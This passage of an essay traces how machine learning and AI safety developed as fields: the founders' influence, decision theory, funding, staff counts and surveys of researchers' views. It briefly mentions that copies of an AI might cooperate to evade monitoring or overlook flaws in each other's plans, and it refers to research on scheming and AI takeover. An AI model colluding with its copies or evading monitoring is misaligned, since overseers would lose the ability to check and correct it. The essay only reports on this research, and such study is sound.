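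If one newcomer joins at 0.5, both camps listen to her, and after three more rounds all seven people are at 0.5. Growth can therefore reunite a divided field if some newcomers start in the middle. But students who train entirely within one specialty will probably start close to that specialty's opinion, and then growth makes both camps larger.

### Machine learning

Machine learning, the study of computer systems that learn from data, is a very large field whose specialties have adopted one approach. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Bernard Koch and David Peterson trace this to a change in how AI researchers judged progress. Until the late 1980s, researchers relied mostly on peer review and one another's opinions. After disappointing results led funders to withdraw, the US government pushed the field towards benchmarks, shared sets of test problems used to score every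 system.

Benchmarks let newcomers see which methods worked without trusting anyone's judgement. In 2012 a deep neural network, a system with many layers of simple connected units, won a well-known competition to identify the contents of photographs. It got about 15% of the images wrong, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Image recognition researchers soon switched to deep networks. Speech researchers had already begun to use them, and translation researchers followed within a few years.

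This was closer to success-biased copying, with an unusually good measure of success. It wasn't an information cascade, because everyone could see the results and test the method themselves. A benchmark normally tests a system on examples it hasn't seen, which gives some protection against the problem in Louis and Dubova's simulations, where theories looked good because they had been fitted to noise. But a benchmark can't show whether a method would do well on tasks it doesn't include.

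Koch and Peterson think benchmarks helped the field absorb new people and make rapid progress, but also discouraged work on anything that wouldn't soon raise a score. As in Mandler's model, an approach that needs years of work before it can compete looks like a failure in the meantime.

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) found that the diversity of topics in AI research had stopped growing in the preceding years, even though the number of papers was rising fast. Research involving private companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research, and it concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing power. It is hard to blame the field's size alone, because its funding, equipment and employers also changed as it grew. A researcher who needs a company's computers may have to work on what interests the company.

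That study describes AI research before chatbots were widely used. AI tools may since have begun to narrow other sciences. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared research that used AI with research that didn't, across 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations. But taken together, the research that used AI covered a range of topics about 4.6% smaller than the research that didn't, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

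Hao and colleagues suggest that AI works best where data are already plentiful, so the scientists who use it gather in those areas. This could happen even if the field hadn't grown. It also resembles the gambler's problem in Mandler's model, because each scientist does better by working where the data are, while the field as a whole explores less.

The comparison is observational, and scientists who already worked on data-rich topics may have been the first to find AI useful. The 4.6% reduction is modest. James Evans co-wrote this paper too, so one circle of collaborators produced much of the evidence that science is narrowing.

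## What the founders of AI safety passed on

Most of the founders of AI safety are still working and still arguing about what they did, so there is plenty of testimony about their influence, but little of it is neutral.

### The early group

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, sorts the field's members into four waves. The first has eleven people, who set up the field's early institutions and spread its early ideas before about 2015. They include the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the cryptographer Wei Dai, and Holden Karnofsky, who later ran the field's largest funder. Ngo, who puts himself in the third wave, warns that his list comes from intuition and gossip.

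Yudkowsky started the Singularity Institute in July 2000 to make powerful AI arrive sooner. It began working on the dangers of AI in 2005, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, though Campos and Schiff give the date as 2003. The forum LessWrong opened in 2009 and grew up around "The Sequences", Yudkowsky's long series of essays on how to think. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought ideas from both institutes to a much larger audience.

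The founders also influenced people outside their own institutes. Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, to Peter Thiel, MIRI's main donor. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Legg is also on Ngo's list.

Ngo finds he still has many of his most insightful conversations with people from the first wave. This could mean the founders were exceptionally able, but Ngo also suggests that people who invented a way of thinking will naturally seem the best at it.

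### Dai's list

Dai has named three attitudes that he thinks the field inherited from Yudkowsky, to its cost:

- The main plan should be to race to build a friendly AI before someone builds an unfriendly one.
- Metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, is a solved problem. Questions about values can wait, but the field must solve decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose.
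- Academic philosophers aren't very good at their jobs, but the problems aren't actually that hard. Researchers in alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, can therefore solve them along the way.

Dai says he opposed racing from the beginning but may not have argued hard enough against the other attitudes because he benefited from them. He already had ideas about decision theory, and people in the field told him they were important. His criticism is more credible because these attitudes raised his standing.

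MIRI seems to have planned to build a friendly AI itself. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, Ngo's retrospective on the field, Dai says MIRI meant to do it with a small team and perhaps only one philosopher. When someone asked for evidence that this was still the plan in 2016, Dai cited a former employee's account and a plan from about 2013 that he couldn't remember MIRI clearly retracting. Ngo expects Dai is overstating this. Another reply was that the plan would at least have failed gracefully, because MIRI meant to work out how agents think before building one.

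Defenders of racing say it can mean working as fast as possible without trying to beat anyone, and that someone can do this while also supporting a ban on dangerous AI. They argue that even a successful ban would only delay dangerous AI, so somebody has to solve the technical problem eventually. Critics answer that most of a field's money and talent goes to whatever it calls its main plan. They add that MIRI, in its early years, kept its research closed and trusted nobody else to build the AI.

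It's harder to show that Yudkowsky is the reason people still want to race to superintelligence. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes how the physicist Max Tegmark divides the field into people who want to race safely and people who don't want to race at all. The racers typically argue that capitalism, weak regulation or China makes superintelligence inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first. An executive who had never heard of Yudkowsky could make the same argument, and Yudkowsky himself now wants a halt.

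Some researchers object to Dai's claim about metaethics because it separates values from decisions, and they think a theory of agents has to explain both. In their view, an agent's values make little sense apart from how they affect its choices. If that's right, the founders' work on decision theory neglected values less than Dai suggests. Others think no correct system of ethics exists, in which case more work on metaethics wouldn't have found one.

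### Why decision theory seemed important

Rival decision theories usually lead to the same choice, but not in Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky discusses in his paper *Timeless Decision Theory*. Suppose a very good predictor offers you two boxes. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only B, and nothing if it expected you to take both. It filled the boxes before you arrived.

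In causal decision theory, you consider only what your choice can cause. Taking both boxes gets you an extra $1,000 whatever is in B, so you should take both. In evidential decision theory, you treat your choice as evidence about what the predictor expected, so you should take only B. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only B receive $990,000 on average, and people who take both receive $11,000. Taking only B does better on average whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

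Yudkowsky wanted a theory that gave better reasons for taking only box B. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives its core as "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The predictor has in effect already run your computation, so choosing its output determines what is in the box. Dai's version became known as updateless decision theory. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he imagines a program that has its own source code and a string of data containing all its memories and sensations, and must choose what to output. Roughly, the program should follow the rule for turning inputs into outputs that would work best across all the situations it might be in.

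Most people rarely face these puzzles, but an AI could face them regularly. Someone could run thousands of copies of it, or read its code to predict what it will do. Yudkowsky argued that an AI using causal decision theory would therefore be easy to exploit. Suppose the AI and a rival must agree on how to split $10, or both get nothing. The rival can predict that the AI will accept one cent, since a cent is better than nothing, so the rival insists on $9.99.

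Yudkowsky argued that even a clever AI that noticed this weakness would fail to repair it, because it would use its existing theory to choose the repair. It would build a successor that still ignored every connection except physical cause and effect, and the rival could exploit the successor in the same way. A critic replied that an AI with good values could prevent any rival from arising if it was the first superintelligence. By 2018, Yudkowsky accepted that a first AI with a limited task might manage with causal decision theory.

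MIRI researchers also had a more modest motive. They thought that the standard theories implied strange choices because nobody properly understood decision-making, and that filling this gap might clarify how AI systems work in general. Before large language models, it was also more plausible that intelligence had a simple mathematical core, and decision theory was a sensible place to look for it.

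### Was it a fluke?

Dai thinks it was a fluke that decision theory, and updateless decision theory in particular, became a central concern in AI safety. If Yudkowsky hadn't existed, or had cared about something else, the field would probably have had other priorities.

His first piece of evidence is that AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where he thinks Yudkowsky's influence is low, show little interest in the subject. A quick search of their websites found no mention of "decision theory" at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. That result was a paper that tested language models on variants of Newcomb's problem, partly because some decision theories might lead a model to overlook flaws in a plan written by another copy of itself.

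Websites don't show what employees discuss in private, though. One researcher outside the companies says that decision theory comes up fairly often when he talks to their safety staff, usually because copies of an AI might cooperate to evade monitoring. Dai replies that LessWrong may have influenced these people. If so, the companies aren't a clean example of a place without Yudkowsky's influence, and a lack of interest there could equally mean that the founders' interest reached the companies and faded. The companies also study existing systems, and might have seen more use for decision theory in 2005, when there were no such systems to experiment on.

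Academic philosophy is a better comparison, because its interest in decision theory doesn't come from Yudkowsky. Dai notes that philosophers show little interest in updateless decision theory. Some have studied related ideas and found them inadequate. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher's critique, examines a later theory by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In that theory, an agent has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output other than the one it actually gives. This is like supposing that 2 + 2 is 5, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate what would follow. The critique suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice, which is at least possible.

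But philosophers mostly ask which choice is rational, while AI researchers ask what kind of agent to build. Even a philosopher who would take both of Newcomb's boxes might build an AI that takes only one, since that AI would probably end up richer. So philosophers could ignore updateless decision theory because it doesn't answer their question. Some do connect the subject to AI, as Liu, Hartmann and Price's *Editorial to "Decision theory and the future of AI"* shows. But Huw Price isn't a complete outsider, since he co-founded a Cambridge centre on existential risk.

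Dai's most unusual evidence comes from Yudkowsky's decision to hold back his theory and drop hints about it, partly to test whether would-be AI researchers could work it out. The Singularity Institute also assigned some of its people to reproduce the theory. According to Dai, none of them got very close until he posted his own theory, which combined a guess at Yudkowsky's idea with his own ideas and those of others on the forum.

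This shows that the idea was hard to find, but not that a larger field would have missed it. A larger field would probably have found the idea without making it central, as with the rare labels in the Grouping Game.

Dai similarly guesses that some people might have come up with something like his theory anyway, but that the field would have seen it as one idea among many. He mentions Gary Drescher, who was independently looking for a decision theory under which one takes only box B. Drescher came up with several and was never convinced that Dai's was the right approach.

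The main reply to Dai is that many of these questions become obvious once people think about digital minds. If a mind is a program, someone can copy it, and the mind then has to consider what its copies will do. The person who made this argument guesses that similar theories would have become popular among his colleagues. But his colleagues already belong to a field that Yudkowsky helped create, so their interest is weak evidence of what would have happened without him.

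Dai's history supports both sides. He had begun to develop similar ideas before he saw Yudkowsky's hints, because he was trying to solve puzzles about how observers should reason when many copies of them may exist. So at least one person reached the questions by another route. However, he hadn't connected them to AI safety, and had mostly given up hope that anyone would be interested. Through Yudkowsky's hints, he saw the connection and found an audience.

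Another version of the reply doesn't depend on digital minds. Before anyone had built a capable AI, decision theory was one of the few ways to reason about one mathematically. Anybody who hoped to prevent the danger in advance had to believe that such reasoning could work, so the people most likely to found the field were also likely to take up decision theory. This makes its early importance less surprising, but doesn't explain why the founders chose it over other kinds of mathematics. Some people in the field have heard that MIRI prioritised decision theory partly because it had researchers who could work on it. If so, the choice depended on who happened to join as well as on what the founders believed.

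The evidence suggests that AI safety researchers would probably have encountered these questions without Yudkowsky, but that he is a large part of why the questions became central.

### Words, forums and philosophers

The founders' vocabulary has lasted better than their early research. Campos and Schiff credit MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute with most of the early influential articles, and note that researchers still use terms the two institutes emphasised, such as "alignment" and "corrigibility" (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down). But by the late 2010s, AI safety papers didn't seem to build directly on much of the early research, apart from the work on decision theory. Drexler's term "nanotechnology" similarly outlasted his research programme.

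The founders also treated the danger mainly as a very difficult technical problem. The worry was older than their work, since the science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had published an essay on surviving superhuman intelligence in 1993. But the technology didn't require a technical view of its risks. Researchers in AI ethics, many of them from philosophy, law and the social sciences, have concentrated on discrimination, surveillance and who holds power. This is partly because they mostly study systems already in use. Still, a field founded by sociologists would probably have asked more about the companies building AI and less about the mathematics of agents.

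Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* is an example of the habit of publishing on forums. One of the field's best-known theories first appeared in this forum post. Dai explains that Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his earlier theory soon, so he decided to combine ideas from the forum with a few of his own. Campos and Schiff point out that such forums lack the formal peer review of academic research.

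Circumstances explain some of this. AI safety had no journals, university programmes or recognised credentials, and several of its founders were students or had no academic post. Dai contrasts AI safety with cryptography and game theory, whose founders were established researchers. People in the AI safety founders' position would probably have published online regardless of their opinion of universities.

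Bostrom, by contrast, worked on the same problem from within a university, and wrote more than a hundred papers in the fourteen years before *Superintelligence*. That record probably helped the book to be taken seriously. If Bostrom had been the field's only founder, its researchers might have published mostly in philosophy journals, and it would probably have grown more slowly at first.

Yudkowsky's writing shows some suspicion of academia. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, he jokes that evidential decision theorists spend their winnings on Caribbean holidays, while causal decision theorists "grit their teeth and go on struggling for tenure". One joke doesn't prove much, but it fits the attitude Dai describes, that academics have talked themselves into a silly answer and clever outsiders can do better.

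Defenders of this attitude say academic philosophers are competent but lacked the right tools, which theoretical computer science now provides. Others add that universities publish too slowly and reward the wrong things, so teaching alignment researchers philosophy would be easier than persuading established philosophers to change subjects. A sceptic replies that turning a problem in ethics into mathematics may remove the part people cared about.

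Dai agrees that academic philosophy has serious problems, but thinks this is a reason to delay advanced AI. He compares an AI company without professional philosophers to a company that tries to build a fusion reactor with engineers and no physicists. When he wrote this, the only philosopher he knew of at an AI company was Amanda Askell at Anthropic. The comparison isn't quite fair, because philosophers don't agree on how ethics works the way physicists largely agree on how fusion works. Hiring several philosophers might give a company several conflicting answers, but it would make the company less likely to mistake one engineer's answer for common sense.

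It's also hard to tell how much of this suspicion of philosophy comes from Yudkowsky. Many of the field's recruits were engineers or scientists, who often have a low opinion of philosophy without ever having read him.

### Funders as founders

Money from outside the early circle changed the field in 2015. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation that Tegmark had co-founded, and joined other donors in pledging $1 billion to start OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky ran, began a programme on AI risk in 2016. According to Campos and Schiff, it quickly became the field's main grantmaker and had granted $330 million by 2023.

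Transformer reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had given $205 million since January 2024. That would bring the total to more than half a billion dollars, if both figures count the same kinds of grant. Neither figure shows what share of the field's money comes from this funder. AI companies pay many safety researchers themselves, so the funder's share of philanthropic money is larger than its share of all spending.

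A funder can shape a field in the same ways as a founder, even if it arrives fifteen years later. Open Philanthropy paid for courses, conferences, fellowships and new organisations, and Campos and Schiff write that this funding let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology". If the people who run these programmes all depend on the same donor, their biases are also less likely to cancel out.

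The new money also reduced the original founders' influence. Campos and Schiff describe a shift in power from MIRI's circle towards people from effective altruism, including Karnofsky and the researchers Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. The newcomers thought the technical problem was easier than MIRI believed and that AI would improve gradually, so they saw more value in experiments on existing systems. Yudkowsky's pessimism lost more influence in this shift than his terminology and forum did.

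However, Karnofsky wasn't simply imposing a donor's taste on the field. GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, assessed the Singularity Institute in 2012 and came to a negative conclusion, but he later came to see AI as a serious risk. Open Philanthropy also helped sustain some of its intellectual rivals by funding MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

### How much early money can do

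Some donors think early grants matter mainly through their effect on the larger community that comes later. Nothing done in a field's early years will make much difference if the field never grows. If it does grow, most of its work will happen later. Early grants can affect who does that work and how they think, because new members adopt the existing culture, recruits hire more recruits, ideas reach new readers, and donors follow one another.

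The history of AI safety offers some support for this. LessWrong had more effect on who entered the field than the Singularity Institute's early papers had on later research. A donor who judged the Future of Humanity Institute only by its planned research would have missed the reputation Bostrom was building. Toby Ord was working there when he co-founded Giving What We Can, which helped start effective altruism and so indirectly brought many more people and much more money into AI safety.

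If newcomers copy existing members as in the Pólya urn, someone who joins a field of 20 people has 50 times as much influence on its later members as someone who joins a field of 1,000. But if half the newcomers make up their own minds, the ratio is only about 7 to 1.

The urn model also assumes that the field will grow with or without the funding, so funding an early researcher changes whose views later members hold but not how many members there are. A donor who funded one of the first 20 people in a field that grew to 2,000 can't claim credit for adding 100 researchers, because most of them would have joined without that grant and learned from someone else.

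Credit is also easy to count more than once. GiveWell's early supporters could claim a share of the credit for Open Philanthropy's $330 million, but so could the donors whose money it was, the staff who chose the grants, and the writers who convinced them that AI was dangerous. If each of these four groups claimed the whole amount, their claims would add up to four times the actual sum.

Even a large grant may change little if others would have paid. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, equal to 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's first donors had pledged. Some people in the field blame the grant for speeding up AI. Campos and Schiff report the reply that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money from someone else, or slightly earlier. This reply probably clears the funder of blame, but it also limits the credit the funder could have claimed if OpenAI had turned out well.

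Stories of great leverage, like histories of successful fields, also leave out the projects that failed. Even when a project succeeded, early donors could hardly have predicted how. Few would have guessed that an Oxford research institute's most important product would be a charitable movement, or that a small AI institute's would be a forum.

The direction of the effect can be as hard to predict as its size. Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that the alignment community planned to advance alignment faster than AI's abilities, but helped the three leading companies pursue human-level AI in the name of safety. The introduction that led Thiel to invest in DeepMind took almost no effort, and may have done more to speed up AI than many of the founders' papers did to make it safe. Someone who recruited for MIRI between 2018 and 2020 recalls that his clearest effect was on a person he had interested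 in AI safety, who left to help make OpenAI's systems more capable.

This doesn't mean the founders should have kept quiet. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, one reader suggests that improving AI's abilities was much easier than making it safe, and that any warning about powerful AI would have inspired some people to build it. If so, the founders may have had no better plan. A donor in 2005 would still have been wrong to assume that a grant would do good if it had a large effect on AI.

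## How AI safety changed as it grew

AI safety is now large enough to test whether views in a field become more alike as it grows. It has more than a thousand full-time workers, and its members have surveyed one another several times since 2020.

### How many people and papers

About 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety, according to the most detailed count, from 2025, which adds up estimates for each organisation it lists. Roughly 600 do technical research and 500 work on policy, advocacy and similar things. For 2022, the same analyst estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. Technical staff have grown by about 21% a year since 2010, doubling every three or four years.

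These figures are rough. The analyst found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, and estimated staff numbers from their websites. One organisation, Apart Research, is listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18, not the 10 on the list, and said that many Chinese groups were missing. But someone at a Cambridge institute listed with 25 people thought only about a quarter of the institute's work belonged on the list.

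The list also has only 90 technical staff at the big AI companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Olson (2026) guessed in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. A large airliner seats around 300 people, so the list could be missing most of the safety staff, unless Olson was counting jobs that the analyst left out.

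A search of preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, found that the number using AI safety phrases rose ninefold, from 427 in 2022 to 3,813 in 2025. The number of technical staff only doubled in that time. If the listed staff had written all of these papers, they would have gone from 1.4 papers each to more than six. More likely, people at other organisations wrote most of the new papers, or authors began to use safety phrases for work they were already doing. Either way, the people who write about AI safety are probably now a much larger and looser group than the community the founders built, which is the only part most surveys reach.

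### Which lines of research grew

A genealogy of the field's research directions, published in July 2026, lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as new organisations, papers and grants. It also gives preprint counts for many of the directions.

| Direction | Who started it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Macrostrategy (broad reasoning about global risks) | Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 | Shrank; the institute closed in 2024 |
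| Agent foundations (the mathematics of ideal agents) | MIRI, which turned from outreach to mathematics in 2013 | Shrank; MIRI moved to policy and communications in 2024 |
| Training from human feedback | Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues, 2017 | 25 preprints in 2021, 1,777 in 2025 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Chris Olah and colleagues, 2020 | 69 preprints in 2021, 657 in 2025 |
| AI control (safeguards that should work even if an AI has bad goals) | Redwood Research, founded in 2021 | Growing |
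| Evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities) | Beth Barnes's ARC Evals, 2022 | Growing; nearly all its grants date from 2024 and 2025 |

Training from human feedback had the steepest rise in the table, which is also the hardest to interpret. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and the model is then trained to give the kind they prefer. The search terms included newer names, such as direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023. Older papers on the same idea may have used other words, so the real increase is probably less than seventyfold. Most of the recent papers also have little to do with safety, because the method became the standard way to make commercial chatbots useful.

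The genealogy also counts events by type. Foundations and strategy, which includes the first two rows of the table, made up 67% of events in 2005–2013 and 6% in 2024–2026. But the earlier figure is six of only nine events. The genealogy also covers recent years much more thoroughly, and warns that the number of events reflects what was easy to collect.

The 2025 staff list supports the general picture, though. Only about 8 of the 620 current technical staff it names are at organisations that specialise in agent foundations, the founders' favourite kind of research.

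But its replacements also began with small groups. Redwood developed AI control with about $25 million from Open Philanthropy between 2021 and 2023, and people who start working on AI control now are likely to learn Redwood's framing of the problem. If Price was right that large fields consist of many small ones, the founders of AI safety lost influence partly because other people founded smaller fields within it.

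### Do researchers agree more than they used to?

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and to divide 100% between five accounts of how it happened and an "other" option (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Seventy-five answered. Many had clear favourites, but they favoured different accounts, so on average all the accounts came out about equally likely.

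The next year Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, asked how likely such a loss was in the first place. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports 44 answers. The closest repeat is a survey of people who attended a 2026 summit for leading figures in the field.

| | May 2021 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 44 of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk | 59 summit attendees |
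| Question | Chance that the future is drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause |
| Median | 30% | 25% |
| Mean | About 40% | 34% |
| Lowest and highest answers | 2% or less, 96% or more | 5%, 95% |

The two surveys differ too much in their questions and samples for the small fall in the median to mean much. But the wide spread of the 2026 answers suggests that the field has not converged on one estimate. The standard deviation is 24 percentage points, so two randomly chosen attendees would typically differ by about 25 points.

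People inside the field may also overestimate how much they agree. In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance of a permanent, drastic loss from unsolved technical problems. When he asked a similar question in 2021, only 11 of the 19 researchers from those organisations put the chance above 10%. He thought opinion had probably shifted since 2017, but also that he should have been less confident.

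Much of the disagreement in 2021 was between MIRI and everyone else. According to a comment in *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, the median answer to that question was 80% among respondents from MIRI and 10% among the others, though only 5 of the 27 people who named an employer worked at MIRI. One would expect such a gap if members of a close-knit organisation mostly learn from one another, or if the organisation hires people who already share its views.

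*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews conducted with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Seven accepted some version of the story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over the world, and two explicitly rejected it. Some were more worried about extreme inequality, or about institutions collapsing as people stopped trusting them.

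They also disagreed about what to do. Six favoured mechanistic interpretability, the most popular research direction among them, but two opposed it. Three opposed calls to pause AI development and one supported them. The interviewer chose people partly for their variety of opinion, so these numbers make the field look more divided than a random sample would. But nobody from MIRI was available, so the interviews leave out one of the field's most distinctive camps.

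Researchers agree more on general statements. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, found that the roughly 125 alignment researchers who answered generally didn't think the field was on track to solve alignment, or that its existing research covered the plausible approaches well. People with quite different beliefs about AI can accept both points, which is the kind of broad agreement Mullins described in specialties.

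Even that agreement may be weakening. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the 17 interviewees, quit his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough to keep AI under control. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Other researchers think the hardest problems are still to come. A few prominent changes of mind don't show the average opinion, but they are a reason not to expect estimates to settle soon.

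### Agreement at a summit

The attendees of the 2026 summit agreed more about timing than about danger. They gave the year by which they thought AI had a 50% chance of being able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036.

They also agreed on one priority, with 43 of the 59 saying the field should direct "more" or "much more" effort to the danger that people use AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent dictatorship. They leaned slightly towards less effort on AI systems that take over by themselves, which had been the founders' main worry. People who expected powerful AI by 2032 wanted more work on this kind of AI takeover, and those who expected it later wanted less.

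A critic objected that the organisers had invited people from one cluster of opinion, given them widely read memos by some of its most respected members, and asked them what they thought. He guessed that this cluster made up about 30% of thinking on the subject. The organisers replied that attendees had voted the memos up themselves and that many had probably answered before reading them. They accepted there could be some effect, but thought it was smaller than he suggested.

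The survey can't settle this, because nobody answered it both before and after reading the memos. Attendees may have reached the same conclusion independently, or they may have chosen an idea they saw becoming popular. Either would produce the same 43 votes, but the votes would be much better evidence for the idea if attendees had reached it independently.

Another researcher distinguished at least six clusters in the field: the one around effective altruism that dominated the summit, MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning, people who study interactions among many AI systems and institutions, and Anthropic. One attendee thought that about two and a half of the other five were decently represented there. Collins believed that at most six schools of thought could hold a field's attention. The match may be a coincidence, since another observer could easily draw the boundaries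 differently.

### Is attention more concentrated?

The 2025 staff list roughly shows how the field divides its effort. Interpretability organisations have about 20% of technical staff, evaluation organisations about 16%, and organisations that work on the safety of language models in general 13%. A third of technical staff are in a miscellaneous category, which includes all of Google DeepMind's safety staff. The list puts each organisation in a single category, so it counts all 40 people at Anthropic as interpretability researchers, though many do other work. As far as the list shows, no direction dominates the way agent foundations and strategy did when the field consisted of a few institutes.

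Interpretability has become popular partly because AI safety as a whole has grown. The number of interpretability preprints for every 100 safety preprints fell slightly, from 20 in 2021 to 17 in 2025. It should have risen if researchers had been abandoning everything else for interpretability. The two counts come from separate searches that only partly overlap, so these figures aren't shares of the field.

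Dan Hendrycks has complained that leaders at Anthropic and associated grantmakers caused a surge of interest in interpretability. Anthropic's own spending seems a more likely cause than grants. The genealogy includes about $764 million of individual grants, of which only about $1 million went specifically to interpretability, though another $84 million had no clear direction and grants for training programmes may have paid for interpretability students. Investors have also become important. The interpretability company Goodfire raised $50 million from them in a single round.

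Grants are therefore a poor guide to what researchers do. Field-building, which includes fellowships and new institutions, received by far the most money, at $326 million. Evaluations received about $97 million. The genealogy compared grants with preprints and found that interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as expected from its grants. Most of that gap could be research that companies paid for themselves.

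Funding has become less concentrated. Until about 2020, nearly all grants came from philanthropists, above all Open Philanthropy. Governments began to spend large amounts in 2023, including about $159 million for Britain's AI safety institute and related projects. Open Philanthropy's share of all grants is about 23%, or about a third using the totals in its annual figures. The true share could be higher, because some government figures are budgets announced but not yet spent.

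The number of organisations has also grown. The genealogy records 24 new ones in 2024, many with one to five people. But a field can gain dozens of organisations while most people in it read the same few authors, and the genealogy counts papers but not their citations. Neither the genealogy nor the staff list divides training places by direction. Testing whether AI safety has acquired a fixed canon would require citation data like that used by Chu and Evans for older fields.

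### Researchers on different islands

The AI professor David Krueger says academics dismissed research on existential risk from AI as "very fringe" until recently. Safety researchers built their own system for training people, funding them and publishing their work, according to Transformer. In 2023, Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary machine learning venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write papers for those venues, and that they were too busy.

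This has drawbacks. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't take part in mainstream academic venues. Another group compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with research in which people thought they had taught apes to use language. They pointed out that a small, overlapping group of authors had written most of the scheming papers, and that people already worried about AI may see what they expect.

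The separation has practical reasons. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time when new models keep appearing. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to a chatbot. A reader who commented on Transformer's article agreed that the field had gained speed but lost outside scrutiny. Of the 17 insiders interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, eight similarly called the field too insular, and four thought its members deferred too much to a few leaders.

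But AI safety is probably less separate from universities than it used to be. About 130 of the technical staff on the 2025 list, or roughly a fifth, work in university groups. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, says safety is now a very popular topic among computer science students. The rapid rise in preprints also suggests that many authors come from outside the old community. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe have suggested less flattering reasons for academics to join: students want advisers, and funders need people to give grants to.

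Company teams are harder to compare with the rest because companies decide what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering. Another former OpenAI researcher said it was much easier to make claims about AI's benefits than about its dangers. Published work could therefore make company researchers look more optimistic, and more alike, than they are.

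Some safety researchers have little contact with AI ethics. Two interviewees said the field had been too quick to dismiss concerns such as racism and concentrated power because extinction would be so much worse. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, argued that safety and ethics researchers often want the same things, including independent audits and proof that a system is safe before a company releases it. He added that stopping a language model from saying something toxic is a good test of whether anyone can control it at all.

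The summit attendees' concern about people using AI to seize power brings them closer to AI ethics. But an attendee worried about a future dictatorship and an ethicist worried about police surveillance today may still read different papers and want different laws. Counting how often the two groups write papers together or cite each other would be a better test of how close they are than comparing their stated concerns.

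The difference is much clearer between safety specialists and machine learning researchers in general. In a 2023 survey of 2,704 machine learning researchers, the median estimate for the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI, such as extinction, was 5%. The summit attendees' median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 25%. The questions differed, but wording alone probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

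People who think AI is harmless rarely choose to work on AI safety, so this gap doesn't show that safety researchers changed one another's minds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety ideas were also the least worried. Learning about the arguments may make people worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to look them up.

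### What changed the field, if not its size?

Better AI models can explain the move away from agent foundations without any appeal to the field's size. Evan Hubinger, who defended MIRI's early research in his interview, said that theoretical work had been the best option when there were no capable models to experiment on, but that experiments became much more useful as models improved. A field of fifty people would probably have noticed this too. Large language models arrived at about the same time as most of the field's new members, so one can't separate the effects of the two by looking at this field alone.

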